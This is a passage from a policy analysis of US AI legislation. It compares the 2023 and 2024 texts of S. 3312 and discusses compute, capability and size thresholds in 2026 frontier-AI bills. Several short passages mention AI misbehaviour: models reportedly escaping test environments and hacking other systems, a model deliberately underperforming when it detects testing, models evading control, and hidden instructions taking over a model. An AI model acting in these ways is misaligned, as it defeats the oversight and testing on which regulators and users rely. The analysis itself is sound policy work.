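The committee also required that the AI system concern "an operational component" involved in direct management, which excludes a utility's payroll software. The Secretary of Homeland Security must have determined that the infrastructure is critical, but the bill does not specify whether the Secretary must name a particular power plant or may designate the whole electricity sector. If every facility needs its own determination, the Secretary could keep the tier very small by issuing few of them.

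The 2023 text adopted a broad federal definition of criminal justice that includes policing, courts, prisons and probation. The 2024 text covers only what a government or its contractor does in those areas, so it excludes a defense lawyer's research tool.

### From significant effects to human judgment

The 2023 text, S. 3312, applied to systems that make decisions with a "legal or similarly significant effect". Similar words in European data-protection law protect people from automated decisions about them, such as a refused loan. In S. 3312, however, the decision had to affect the collection of biometric data, the operation of infrastructure, or criminal justice, and the clause did not mention the person concerned. One odd result is that, on a literal reading, a face-matching decision has no effect on collection, because the software compares images after a camera has captured them.

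Under the 2024 text, a system qualifies if it makes a decision in one of the three fields, or if it is used to "substantially replace or facilitate the discretionary human decisionmaking process". The second condition covers software that only advises. For example, a control-room operator might accept nearly every recommendation that an AI system makes. Under the 2023 text, the utility could have argued that the operator made the decisions, but the 2024 text removes that argument.

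It also removes any requirement that the decision be important. A tool that finds maintenance manuals for a grid engineer arguably facilitates decisions about the grid. The grammar leaves unclear whether "substantially" applies to "facilitate" as well as to "replace". If it applies only to "replace", the risk condition is the main thing keeping trivial tools out of the tier.

### How likely must the harm be?

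In 2023 the sponsors listed four qualities that make a risk to individuals significant: "severe, high-intensity, high-probability, and long-duration". Because the list uses "and", a risk apparently must have all four.

A utility's controller might have a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a midwinter blackout that kills 200 people. Over 20 years of service, the chance of such a blackout is about 0.2 percent. Few people would call that a high probability, so the controller would not pose a significant risk under the 2023 text, even if the blackout killed 20,000. A controller with a frequent but mild fault would not qualify either, because the harm would not be severe. The text would cover only controllers likely to cause severe and lasting harm, which no competent utility would use.

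Small risks also add up across an industry. If 300 utilities each ran a controller with the same independent 1-in-10,000 annual risk of causing a fatal blackout, each could truthfully report that its own controller was very unlikely to fail. But the chance of at least one fatal blackout across the industry would be about 3 percent in any year and 45 percent over 20 years.

The committee turned most of the four requirements into alternatives. Under the 2024 text, a significant risk is either a risk of "high-impact, severe, high-intensity, or long-duration harm" or a high probability of "substantial harm". The controller now qualifies because a fatal blackout is severe, even if it is unlikely. The second alternative covers harm that is less serious but more likely. For example, a water company's chlorine-dosing system with a one-in-three chance each year of making several hundred people ill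 for a day would qualify if Commerce considered that illness substantial.

The committee probably overcorrected. Under a literal reading, a one-in-ten-billion chance of a single death is still a risk of severe harm, so almost any AI system that operates a power line or a railroad signal would qualify. A court might infer some minimum probability from the ordinary meaning of "significant", but companies could not count on that. Aviation regulators require worse failures to be rarer, with a limit of about one in a billion per flight hour for those that would destroy an airliner. Congress could adopt a similar scale for AI or tell Commerce to write one.

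### Did the wording come from Europe?

The amendments that the European Parliament adopted on 14 June 2023 defined a significant risk by the "combination of its severity, intensity, probability of occurrence, and duration of its effects". S. 3312, which Thune introduced five months later, lists the same four qualities in the same order.

S. 3312 also uses the term "deployer", which the Parliament had substituted for "user" in the European Commission's proposal. According to the US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023), the Parliament would treat a system as high-risk only if it had a listed use and also posed a significant risk. S. 3312 has the same structure. The bill's 2023 definition of an AI system resembles the Commission's original one, as both refer to "human-defined objectives" and list "content, predictions, recommendations, or decisions" in that order. This similarity is weaker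 evidence, because "human-defined objectives" already appeared in a 2020 US law.

The drafters probably took the four-part test from the Parliament's text, directly or through another document. No official explanation confirms this, and the committee reported the bill "without written report", according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024*. In his floor speech, Thune criticized the EU's "heavy-handed regulatory regime" rather than presenting it as a model.

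If the American drafters did borrow the test, they changed its effect. The Parliament's version lets a regulator weigh the four factors together, so great severity can make up for low probability. The controller's 1-in-10,000 chance of killing 200 people averages 0.02 deaths a year, the same as a 1-in-100 chance of killing two. A European regulator could have treated both risks as significant. The American drafters added "high" to probability and required a system to meet each factor separately, so great severity can no longer make up for low probability.

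### When coverage depends on a violation

Under the 2023 text, a significant risk to either safety or constitutional rights was enough to make a system critical-impact. Its four-part test was still a problem for rights, because an unlawful detention that lasts an hour may be serious but is hard to describe as long-lasting harm.

The committee separated the safety and rights criteria. A system now qualifies if it poses a significant risk to safety or if its use "violates" constitutional rights, whereas previously a risk to those rights was enough.

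This makes the definition circular. Suppose a company plans to run a face-search service for a police department. If the service counts as critical-impact, the company must assess it at least 30 days before launch. But to know whether it counts, the company would first have to determine whether the service violates the Constitution, which is the kind of question an assessment is supposed to help answer. Courts usually decide that question only after someone has been searched or arrested and has sued, perhaps years later.

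The company would also have little reason to file. If it sent Commerce an assessment because its service affected rights, it would implicitly admit that the service was unconstitutional. Its lawyers would advise it to conclude that there was no violation and that the bill did not apply. If they were wrong, the service would already be unlawful, with or without a certificate.

Private companies can also avoid the constitutional-rights part of the condition, because the Constitution mainly restrains governments. A shop that scans its customers' faces generally can't violate the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches, though a contractor working for the police sometimes can. For most private systems, therefore, only the safety part matters. Congress could fix the circularity by covering any system that poses a significant risk of violating constitutional rights, but to reach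 private firms it would also have to refer to rights under other laws.

### The high-impact tier

The committee did include other federal law in the lower tier. Under the 2024 text, a system that decides who gets a loan, a job or another listed benefit is high-impact only if it poses a significant risk to safety or violates rights under the Constitution "or Federal law". Federal civil rights statutes bind private lenders, landlords and employers, so a biased credit model can meet this condition. However, the word "violates" causes the same circularity here.

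The 2023 text covered only systems "specifically developed" to make such decisions. It would not have covered a landlord's use of a general chatbot to screen tenants, because nobody built the chatbot for that purpose. The committee changed "developed" to "deployed", so that use now counts.

The critical-impact definition includes the word "facilitate", which the high-impact definition lacks. Software that ranks job applicants for a manager who then makes a real choice is therefore probably not high-impact, but software with a similarly limited advisory role in a grid control room could be critical-impact. The difference is defensible if the sponsors wanted to cover more systems where an error can kill, but the word also affects criminal justice, where the harm is often a loss of liberty.

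### Deployers, developers and end users

The bill has to assign the duties for any system that qualifies. Senator John Thune's office promised a "clear distinction" between developers and deployers in its statement on the committee's vote, *Thune Applauds Passage of Bipartisan AI Bill in Senate Commerce Committee* (2024). A deployer uses or operates a system or, under the 2024 text, substantially modifies or retrains it. A developer "initially" designs, codes, produces or owns the system as a baseline model and is not its deployer.

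An organization that is solely an end user has no deployer's duties. The 2023 text left "end user" undefined, which was a serious gap, because a utility that bought a controller and switched it on could plausibly call itself either an end user or a deployer. Under the 2024 text, an end user obtains the system from a deployer that files the required report or assessment, and does not substantially modify it. The result depends on how the utility buys its controller:

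- If the utility licenses a copy and runs it on its own computers, the vendor is the developer and the utility is the deployer.
- If the vendor runs the controller on its own servers and files the assessment, the vendor is the deployer and the utility is an end user.
- If the utility takes the same service but trains the controller on data from its own grid, the utility becomes a deployer too.

An end user is protected only if its vendor files the paperwork. For example, if the vendor running a utility's controller never files, the utility no longer fits the definition of an end user and may become a deployer without knowing it. A careful customer would ask for proof of filing before signing the contract.

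The definition of a developer excludes a company that deploys the same system. Under a strict reading, section 209, the 2024 clause on companies with both roles, would therefore apply only to a firm that developed one product and deployed another. The committee presumably meant the clause to cover companies that run their own models, and a court would probably read it that way.

Only nongovernmental deployers have to certify critical-impact systems, so the city department that supplies Los Angeles with electricity could run the same controller as a private utility without certifying it. The high-impact tier instead applies to "each deployer", which seems to include a state agency that uses AI to decide on benefits. But the Congressional Budget Office's *Summary Estimates of Legislation Ordered Reported* (2024) found no intergovernmental mandates in the bill, meaning no enforceable duties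 on state, local or tribal governments. Congress would need to clarify whether the high-impact tier covers these governments.

### Six systems under both texts

The table applies the definitions to six systems and gives the step that decides each case.

| System | 2023 text | 2024 text |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition in a shop | Fails at the risk condition, if not earlier | Probably fails at the risk condition |
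| Grid-balancing controller at a private utility | Fails at the risk condition | Passes every step |
| Chatbot that drafts police reports | Fails at the link to a decision | Probably fails at the risk condition |
| Police department's own prediction tool | No duty, because the deployer is a government body | No duty, for the same reason |
| Hospital triage software | Probably fails at the field of use | Fails at the field of use |
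| General model able to mount cyberattacks | Fails at the field of use | Fails at the field of use |

**Face recognition in a shop.** The shop compares every visitor's face with a list of suspected shoplifters. If visitors haven't consented, this falls within the biometric field, and under the 2024 text a match is clearly a decision about analyzing biometric data. The risk requirement is harder to meet. A private shop can't normally violate constitutional rights, so Commerce would have to show a danger to safety. It could argue that guards sometimes injure people whom the software has wrongly matched. The 2024 text gives that argument some support because it sets no minimum probability, but a court might well find it strained. The typical private use of biometric identification would therefore probably not count as critical-impact, even though biometric identification comes first in the bill's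 list of uses.

A **grid-balancing controller** directly manages electrical infrastructure by raising and lowering power output from moment to moment, and it makes the decisions itself. It doesn't count as critical-impact under the 2023 text, but only because a fatal blackout is unlikely. Under the 2024 text, it counts if the Secretary of Homeland Security has determined that the grid is critical.

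A vendor's chatbot turns body-camera recordings into draft police reports, which officers edit and sign. The chatbot does not make a decision, so it does not count as critical-impact under the 2023 text. Under the 2024 text, it arguably facilitates the officer's judgment about what to report, and later the prosecutor's judgment about whom to charge. An invented detail could help send an innocent person to prison. That harm is mainly to the person's rights, and the definition covers it only if the use of the chatbot violates the Constitution. Until a court found a violation, the vendor could reasonably treat its product as outside the bill.

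A city police department that writes its own software to assign patrols to the streets where it expects crime would not have to certify it, because the department is not a nongovernmental organization and nobody else deploys the tool. This is true even though the software makes criminal justice decisions and might meet the risk condition if the patrols led to unlawful searches. If a contractor ran the same software for the department, the contractor might have to certify it.

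Hospital triage software ranks emergency patients by how urgently they need care. A large hospital might count as critical infrastructure under the 2023 text, but ranking patients does not clearly count as managing that infrastructure. The 2024 list omits health care. The software could still be high-impact, since it affects access to care and a mistake can kill, but under the 2024 text only if it makes the decision or substantially replaces the nurse's judgment. If it only advises the nurse, the hospital may not even have to send Commerce a report.

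A general model might be able to find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks even though its developer sells it as an office assistant. That ability alone would not make it a critical-impact system, because the definition covers what a system "is used or intended to be used" for. If a utility built the model into its controller, the utility would become the deployer of a critical-impact system. A criminal who used the model to take over a power grid might also literally become its deployer, but that classification would not help anyone. Later bills address this gap with thresholds based on a model's capabilities or the computing power used to train it.

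Of the six cases, only the controller clearly qualifies, and only under the amended text. Some systems outside these cases would also qualify, such as railroad dispatching software and AI that runs a private water plant. On a close reading, the tier mostly covers AI used in privately owned physical infrastructure, and it covers much less of biometrics and criminal justice than the bill's headline definition suggests.

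### The case for a short list, and the objections

The argument for a short list is that companies can easily tell whether it covers them. A retailer with a shopping chatbot, for example, would not need a lawyer to know that it is not covered. Thune made this case in his floor speech, contrasting the bill with President Biden's executive order on AI. He argued that the order would let agencies regulate even the algorithms that recommend films on Netflix, while his bill would apply only to "complex decisions in high-risk sectors". The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised the bill as narrowly targeted.

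A short list should also burden fewer firms and let a small staff at Commerce concentrate on the most dangerous uses. But nobody, including the Congressional Budget Office, has counted the firms that would be covered. The office could not tell whether certification would cost the private sector more than $200 million a year, because Commerce had not written the standards, though it expected the bill's reporting and disclosure duties to cost little. The list also gives companies less predictability than it appears to, since a company that finds its field on the list must still interpret "facilitate" and "significant risk".

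Some in industry thought even this list was too long. According to R Street's *Is AI Policy Compromise Possible?*, an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, called the 2023 scope "incredibly broad" and warned against setting standards before the government understood what each sector needed. If the four-part risk test meant what it appears to mean, the 2023 text covered almost nothing. Her criticism fits the 2024 text better. Adding a minimum probability and a clear rule that a tool must "substantially" facilitate a decision would address much of her concern and still leave the grid controller covered.

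The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, supported the bill's approach but asked lawmakers to focus on "the uses of the technology, not the sector". Its statement appears in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023*, a collection of endorsements from Senator John Thune's office. The bill already does much of what the group wanted, because a system does not enter the critical-impact tier just by being used in the electricity industry. IBM also endorsed the bill in that collection, calling it balanced. But IBM sells AI that other companies run, and the bill would let Commerce fine only deployers, so IBM's endorsement is not strong evidence that deployers would find the burden light.

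R Street, a free-market think tank that generally liked the bill, asked who would be responsible for compliance when AI is open-source, since many people may write it and anyone may change it. The bill's definitions partly settle this, because whoever runs the system is the deployer, whatever its origin. But a developer has to supply information only if it "agrees to provide technologies or services" to the deployer. A volunteer who posts a free model online probably hasn't agreed to that, so a utility that built its controller on the model would have to certify the controller without any right to information about how the volunteer trained the model.

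Civil liberties groups object that the list leaves too much out. *AI Legislation Scorecard* (Williams, 2024) sets out what the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy advocacy group, thinks any strong AI law should contain. It does not assess S. 3312 in particular, but the bill would do poorly on several of its criteria. EPIC wants AI laws to cover all consequential uses, even when AI is not the main factor in a decision, with no broad exceptions for government or national security. It would also ban one-to-many face recognition, which S. 3312 would let companies certify.

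The exception for government is the hardest of these choices to defend. A wrongful arrest does the same harm whether the police wrote the software or bought it as a service, and a department could avoid certification by bringing its contractor's work in-house. The sponsors may have wanted to avoid a constitutional dispute over how far Congress can direct state and local police. Congress could apply the standards less directly through grants. Where a bill pays for states to adopt AI, EPIC would make the money conditional on meeting the same standards as private companies.

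Other groups are mainly concerned about discrimination. The Leadership Conference called for enforceable AI legislation that protects against bias in *American public is calling for federal privacy and AI guardrails* (2026), when the Commerce Committee considered a different set of technology bills in August 2026. Under S. 3312, most private discrimination would fall into the high-impact tier, where a company files a report but doesn't have to certify anything. Supporters can reply that existing civil rights law still prohibits biased loan and hiring decisions. But that law is mostly enforced after the harm has occurred, and applicants may never learn that software rejected them.

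EPIC also wants laws that suspend or ban certain AI uses to include a process for adding more, and a certification law could include one too. S. 3312 has no such process. The Secretary of Homeland Security can determine that more infrastructure is critical, but only within the six listed kinds, and Commerce cannot add a use. If AI triage began to cause deaths in hospitals, Congress would have to pass another law before anyone had to certify it. Letting Commerce add uses would make the list less predictable, and opponents of the bill already fear that the department would read its powers broadly. A compromise would be to let Commerce add a use only after public comment and on evidence of serious harm, and to give companies a year to comply.

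## Should uses or capabilities trigger testing?

S. 3312 would have selected systems for testing based on their uses, while most of the 2026 bills base selection on the model itself. This choice largely determines who does the testing, because rules about uses apply mainly to deployers and rules about models apply to developers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that state and international rules for frontier AI also differ in which companies and models they cover, though their methods are similar.

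Congress could require testing based on a system's use, the computing power used to train it, its measured capabilities, or its developer's size. Ideally, the trigger would track danger closely and be easy for a regulator to check before any harm occurred. In practice, the triggers that are easiest to check tend to be the weakest indicators of danger.

### Lists of risky uses

A regulator applies a list of uses by comparing it with a system's purpose, which usually appears in the company's contracts, manuals and advertising. This check is easy, but a company can describe its product in a way that avoids the list. Three existing rules use such lists.

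| Rule | What makes a use risky | Who has duties | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | It appears on a list covering eight areas | Suppliers and deployers | Duties begin in December 2027 |
| Memorandum M-25-21 | AI is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects rights or safety | Federal agencies | In force |
| Colorado's 2026 law | AI materially influences a "consequential decision" | Developers and deployers | Takes effect in January 2027 |

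The EU list covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, policing, migration, and the courts and elections. It is much broader than the top tier of S. 3312 and includes emergency patient triage and software that picks shoppers' faces out of a crowd. A supplier can exempt a listed system by documenting that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only prepares material for a person to assess, but systems that profile individuals cannot be exempted. The European Commission can add uses within the eight areas without a new law, a power that S. 3312 did not give to Commerce. EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone the duties for listed uses by 16 months, so there is no evidence yet of how the list works in practice.

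M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, binds the federal agencies that S. 3312 left out. It combines a general criterion with a list of uses that it presumes to be "high-impact", such as the safety-critical functions of electrical grids. Since April 2026, agencies have had to test such systems before using them and apply other safeguards, or stop using them. But an agency's own officials decide whether a listed use is actually high-impact in a particular case, and its chief AI officer can waive the safeguards.

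Colorado's legislature passed a broad AI law in 2024, postponed it, and then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one. The new law still singles out consequential decisions, such as those about jobs, housing, lending and health care, but they will trigger disclosure rather than testing. It drops the impact assessments that the 2024 law would have required from deployers and relies mainly on notices and an opportunity for human review.

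The three rules differ on how much the AI must contribute to a decision. For example, software that ranks job applicants for a manager who then reads every application is probably not a "principal basis" for the decision under the federal memorandum. It could well "materially influence" the decision under Colorado's law, and the EU rule covers it because the ranking profiles people. S. 3312 was broader still within its three fields, since a tool only had to "facilitate" human judgment.

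Lists of uses wrongly include harmless software used in dangerous fields, and they miss dangerous uses nobody thought to list. They also miss harm that occurs before anyone has a use for the model. Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, complained in November that AI companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems", according to her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A model that escapes during testing has no customers yet, so a list of uses would not cover it.

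### Training compute

A floating-point operation is one calculation on numbers with a decimal point, such as multiplying 3.1 by 2.7. Training a model takes an enormous number of them, which gradually adjust its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. Engineers estimate the total by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, then by six. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training data needs about 6 × 10^25 operations, or 6 followed by 25 zeros.

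That model would fall between the two best-known thresholds. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

A regulator can check the number of operations from the hardware, and no other trigger gives as much notice with as little room for dispute. Suppose a company uses 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and keeps them 40 percent busy. They perform 8 × 10^18 operations a second and reach 10^26 after about 145 days. The company knows this before it starts, and the regulator can confirm it afterwards from electricity bills or cloud invoices.

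However, the number of operations measures effort, and a developer can put a lot of effort into a mediocre model. Conversely, a specialist model trained on genetic sequences may be dangerous at a small fraction of the size of a general chatbot, so the 2023 order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological data. A compute threshold also doesn't account for ways a developer can improve a model's answers after training, such as giving it more time to reason or better tools.

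In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of the AI developer Anthropic, gave stronger evidence against the 10^26 threshold. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. Public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high, so a regulator relying on them could have wrongly believed that the threshold covered these models. A threshold meant for the most capable models therefore already misses some of them, although Kaplan's figures concern one company and competitors may train less efficiently.

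### How a fixed threshold erodes

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho and colleagues (2025), estimates the gain at about sixfold a year. Assume that on 1 January 2027 a developer needs 10^26 operations to produce a model with some dangerous skill, such as planning an attack on a water system, and that efficiency keeps improving at that rate. The costs in the last column are based on the chips in the earlier example, at $2 an hour each.

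| 1 January | Operations needed for the same skill | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10^26 | $139 million |
| 2028 | 1.7 × 10^25 | $23 million |
| 2029 | 2.8 × 10^24 | $3.9 million |
| 2030 | 4.6 × 10^23 | $640,000 |

By the spring of 2028, the number of operations needed to produce the skill would fall below the EU's threshold as well. By 2030, a developer could produce the skill with less than half a percent of the operations that trigger the law, at a price many universities and criminal groups could afford.

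The sixfold rate is an average across many tests, and progress on a particular skill could be slower. Some efficiency gains may also appear only in very large training runs. But the conclusion does not depend on the exact rate. If efficiency tripled each year, the skill would still need only 3.7 × 10^24 operations by 2030.

Congress could lower the threshold each year to match, which would keep it close to the dangerous skill. But a lower threshold would cover many more developers, and the main advantage of a high one is that it affects only a handful of companies. The European Commission's guidelines use 10^23 operations as a rough mark for any general-purpose model, so a threshold of 4.6 × 10^23 would include many ordinary products.

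Much therefore depends on who can move the line, and how quickly:

- Under the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), Commerce would recommend changes to Congress at least every two years, based on what models could do to create chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. At the sixfold rate, the threshold could be 36 times too high when the first recommendation arrived, and Congress would still have to act on it.
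- A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal gave the task to the Secretary of Energy. A new definition would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains.
- The EU lets the Commission change the threshold itself. The Commission can also designate a model below the line on other evidence, such as test results or the number of users, and a developer above the line can argue that its model poses no systemic risk.

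The European version resists erosion best because its threshold is only a presumption. It also gives officials more discretion, which American companies and many Republicans would dislike.

### Measured capabilities

A capability trigger would apply to any model that can do certain dangerous things, whatever its training cost. The regulator would choose the skills, such as breaking into a protected computer network or guiding a novice through making a pathogen, and set a score above which the full duties apply. This trigger most closely matches legislators' concerns, and it does not weaken as training becomes cheaper.

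A capability trigger is circular, though, because someone has to test a model to find out whether the law requires testing it. A rule that applied to every model would burden thousands of developers whose products could not reach the threshold. If developers chose which models to screen, the careless ones would screen the fewest. A workable capability trigger therefore needs a first filter that is easy to apply, and compute is the obvious candidate.

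The score also depends on the test conditions. Suppose a model breaks into a practice network in 20 percent of attempts, and the legal threshold is 50 percent. If it gets ten independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 percent. An attacker can usually try more than once, so 89 percent is the more realistic figure, but a developer would prefer to report 20 percent. To make the threshold meaningful, Commerce would have to specify the number of attempts, the time allowed and the tools available.

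A trigger based on capabilities wrongly includes models that do well on exams but are of little help in a real laboratory. It also includes tools that security teams use to find weaknesses in their own networks, since attack and defense require many of the same skills. It misses skills that no one has thought to test and skills that appear only after a customer gives the model new tools or further training. A model might also deliberately perform worse when it can tell it is being tested.

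Some developers accept government measurement in principle. OpenAI's federal blueprint would make a stronger CAISI the government's main institution for evaluating frontier models, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The center would also measure recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build more capable AI. But the blueprint would also preempt state laws, so OpenAI was offering to accept federal evaluation as part of a deal that had other benefits for the company.

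A regulator could also name models one at a time. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), from the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, provides for the "designation of covered models" whose developers would report incidents to Commerce. Designation lets officials combine several kinds of evidence and tells developers clearly whether their models are covered. The process would be slow if companies challenged each decision in court, and a model might be obsolete by the time the case ended.

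### The developer's size and spending

Company size is the easiest trigger to apply, because large companies already keep audited accounts. It also puts the duties on firms that can afford them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the broad draft circulated in June defined a "large frontier developer" as one with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The draft also set a revenue threshold for the basic category of frontier developer, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists among the draft's departures from recent state laws.

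Revenue alone is a poor guide to danger. A research company could raise $5 billion from investors, train one of the world's most capable models and sell nothing, in which case its revenue would be zero. The FRONTIER Act, as Obernolte and Trahan introduced it in July, therefore adds a test of spending on AI. The tiers in the bill text on Trahan's website look back over 36 months and include affiliated companies:

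- A large frontier developer has gross revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on developing AI.
- A very large frontier developer has gross revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion.

Each higher tier carries the duties of the tiers below it, according to the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The revenue floor for a large developer averages less than $17 million a year, far below the June draft's $500 million, so the spending test mostly determines which developers count as large.

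But a company must meet both criteria to be covered. The research company with $5 billion and no sales would still be exempt, as would a developer that trained a frontier model unusually cheaply and had spent only $900 million in three years. If efficiency keeps improving, more developers will fall below the spending threshold as well as the compute threshold. Congress could cover the research company by requiring either criterion instead of both, although a company with $50 million in revenue and one frontier model would then have the same duties as a much richer one.

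A size test alone would also cover large firms whose models are harmless. The FRONTIER Act avoids this by applying its tiers only to companies that have trained a frontier model. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, the Act would also create a public registry of developers in the large tier and above and require them to disclose their owners. This disclosure should make it harder for a company to appear smaller than it is by splitting its spending among subsidiaries.

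### What the 2026 bills cover

The July text of the FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (extra training that adapts a finished model), so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting the work into two runs of 6 × 10^25 operations each.

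Oddly, under the fine-tuning rule, a university that slightly adapts a free model already above the threshold may count as having trained a frontier model of its own. The size tiers prevent most of the damage, because the duties to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor apply only to large developers. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one to pass on some of its skill, may fall outside the count altogether. The small model is not a modification of the larger one, so on a natural reading only its own training counts toward the threshold.

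A large developer's framework has to apply to each of its frontier models. Given Kaplan's figures, Anthropic might qualify as a large developer because it trained one model with more than 10^26 operations, yet not have to apply its framework to a more capable model trained with less compute.

The bill's provision for updating the thresholds makes this worse. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security must review the compute and size thresholds at least every two years but may only raise them. Yet the bill also tells the Under Secretary to set them at the level that best includes the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency", which are the main reason to lower a threshold. An official who concluded that models trained with 10^25 operations had become dangerous would be required to cover them but could not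 lower the threshold to do so.

The sponsors may have wanted the law to cover only the few most capable models at any time. If those models keep using more compute, the compute threshold has to rise or the law will eventually cover every developer. But the bill's stated test is catastrophic risk, and a model does not become safer because a competitor has built a better one. Deleting the rule that the threshold can only rise would let the Under Secretary raise or lower it based on the evidence.

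Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Obernolte is not formally on the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking. Two rivals to the bill appeared in the first week of December.

Jacobs, Celeste Maloy (a Utah Republican) and Don Beyer (a Virginia Democrat) published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. The sponsors say the bill concerns "frontier artificial intelligence" and call the companies with duties under it "frontier labs". Their November announcement gives no numerical threshold, and Jacobs said that the bill was "built to adapt as the technology changes". The draft would have government evaluators test models before internal as well as external deployment, so it would cover models that developers use only internally.

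Adaptability matters more here than in the other bills because, as Hashim and colleagues point out, most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. If efficiency improves sixfold in a year, it improves almost fifteenfold in 18 months. Even if the final bill set a fixed limit of 10^26 operations, developers could reach the same capability with fewer than 7 × 10^24 by the time most of the law took effect.

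Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act in the Senate on 3 December. In a release carried by Targeted News Service, his office presents it as oversight of "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development". Those two adjectives point to different triggers. A law for the most advanced models can use a threshold that moves with the industry, whereas one for the most dangerous needs an absolute measure of what a model can do. MONITOR would require approval before a developer released an advanced model, so an error in its definition would be more serious than in a bill that required only a report. Such an error could make a harmless model wait for a license or let a dangerous one go on sale without review.

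### Can a deployer inspect a general model?

The first argument for regulating the model is that companies now build AI products on general models, which have no single intended use. The maker of a pacemaker knows what the device is for and can test it for that purpose. The developer of a general model may never learn that people are using it to draft wedding speeches or to help run a power grid.

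A rule about uses therefore places the duty on the company that gives the model a purpose, such as the utility that builds it into a grid controller. But the utility did not train the model and usually cannot examine its training data or parameters. It may only be able to send the model queries over the internet. It can run thousands of simulated storms and still miss a fault that appears only under a rare instruction. If it does find a fault, it cannot repair the model, so it must work around the fault or change supplier.

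Testing by deployers alone is also wasteful. If 300 utilities built controllers on the same model and each spent $200,000 checking whether hidden instructions could take it over, they would spend $60 million repeating the same test. The developer could run the test once, with better access to the model, and fix any fault it found for everyone.

Those who prefer a list of uses reply that harm depends on context, which the developer can't see. For example, face-matching software might wrongly match two strangers once in every 100,000 comparisons. On a phone, it compares a thief's face once, with the owner's, so the risk is tiny. If a shop with 10,000 visitors a week uses the same software to compare each of them with a list of 500 suspected shoplifters, it makes five million comparisons and about 50 false matches every week. Testing the software alone could not reveal this difference, because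 its accuracy is the same in both cases.

The reply is convincing for errors of this kind. The harm a mistake does depends on how many people it affects, whether a person checks the result, and how easily someone can undo the decision, all of which the deployer controls. The reply is weaker for deliberate misuse and for loss of control. A person who wants help with a biological weapon will not register as the deployer of a high-risk system, and only the developer can find out beforehand whether the model would help. The disagreement is partly about which of these harms deserves attention first.

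### Covering both

A two-track law would use both triggers. Developers of the most capable models would test for dangers that arise from the model itself, and deployers in listed fields would test the finished system in its setting. The EU AI Act already has this structure, with one set of duties for general-purpose models and another for high-risk uses. It is too early to tell from the Act whether the combination works, because the high-risk duties do not apply yet.

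American proposals have tended to base testing on either uses or capabilities. S. 3312 covered only uses. *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the June draft concentrated on frontier developers and left most deployers outside its direct scope. The principles that Cantwell published in October suggest a broader law, since the Senate Commerce Committee says they are meant to address "catastrophic risks and other AI harms".

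The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk shows why a law about models isn't enough on its own. The risk must be of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. A grid controller that misjudged midwinter demand and caused a blackout that killed 200 people would have done none of these things. The definition excludes mistakes like this, however many people they kill. It would also exclude a thousand wrongful arrests, because each would be a separate incident.

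Two tracks would cost more than one because Commerce would need experts in power grids and policing as well as in frontier models, and a company that runs its own model in a listed field would have to satisfy both sets of rules. The law could limit the duplication by letting a deployer rely on the developer's test results for questions about the model itself. In the utilities example, each controller would then need testing only on its own grid. For this to work, the developer would have to tell the utility enough to judge whether the results apply, including the version tested and the faults found.

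The trigger for the model track should probably combine compute, spending and measured capabilities. Developers would have to notify Commerce when a model crossed compute and spending thresholds, and the model's measured capabilities would then determine whether the heavier duties applied. Commerce would need the power to add capable models below the thresholds and release harmless ones above them. The use track could keep a short list like the one in S. 3312, with the repairs to its risk test. Some products would still fall outside both tracks, such as a companion chatbot for teenagers built on a small free model, and other laws would have to cover them.

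S. 3312 did not solve the hardest practical problem, which is that a developer may update a model after a utility has certified the controller built on it. If 300 utilities had to retest before using each update, developers would hesitate to release even security fixes. A reasonable rule would require the developer to keep the old version available for a fixed period, say 90 days, and state what had changed, so that a utility could rerun the affected tests before switching. Urgent security fixes would need an exception allowing utilities to install them first and test afterward.

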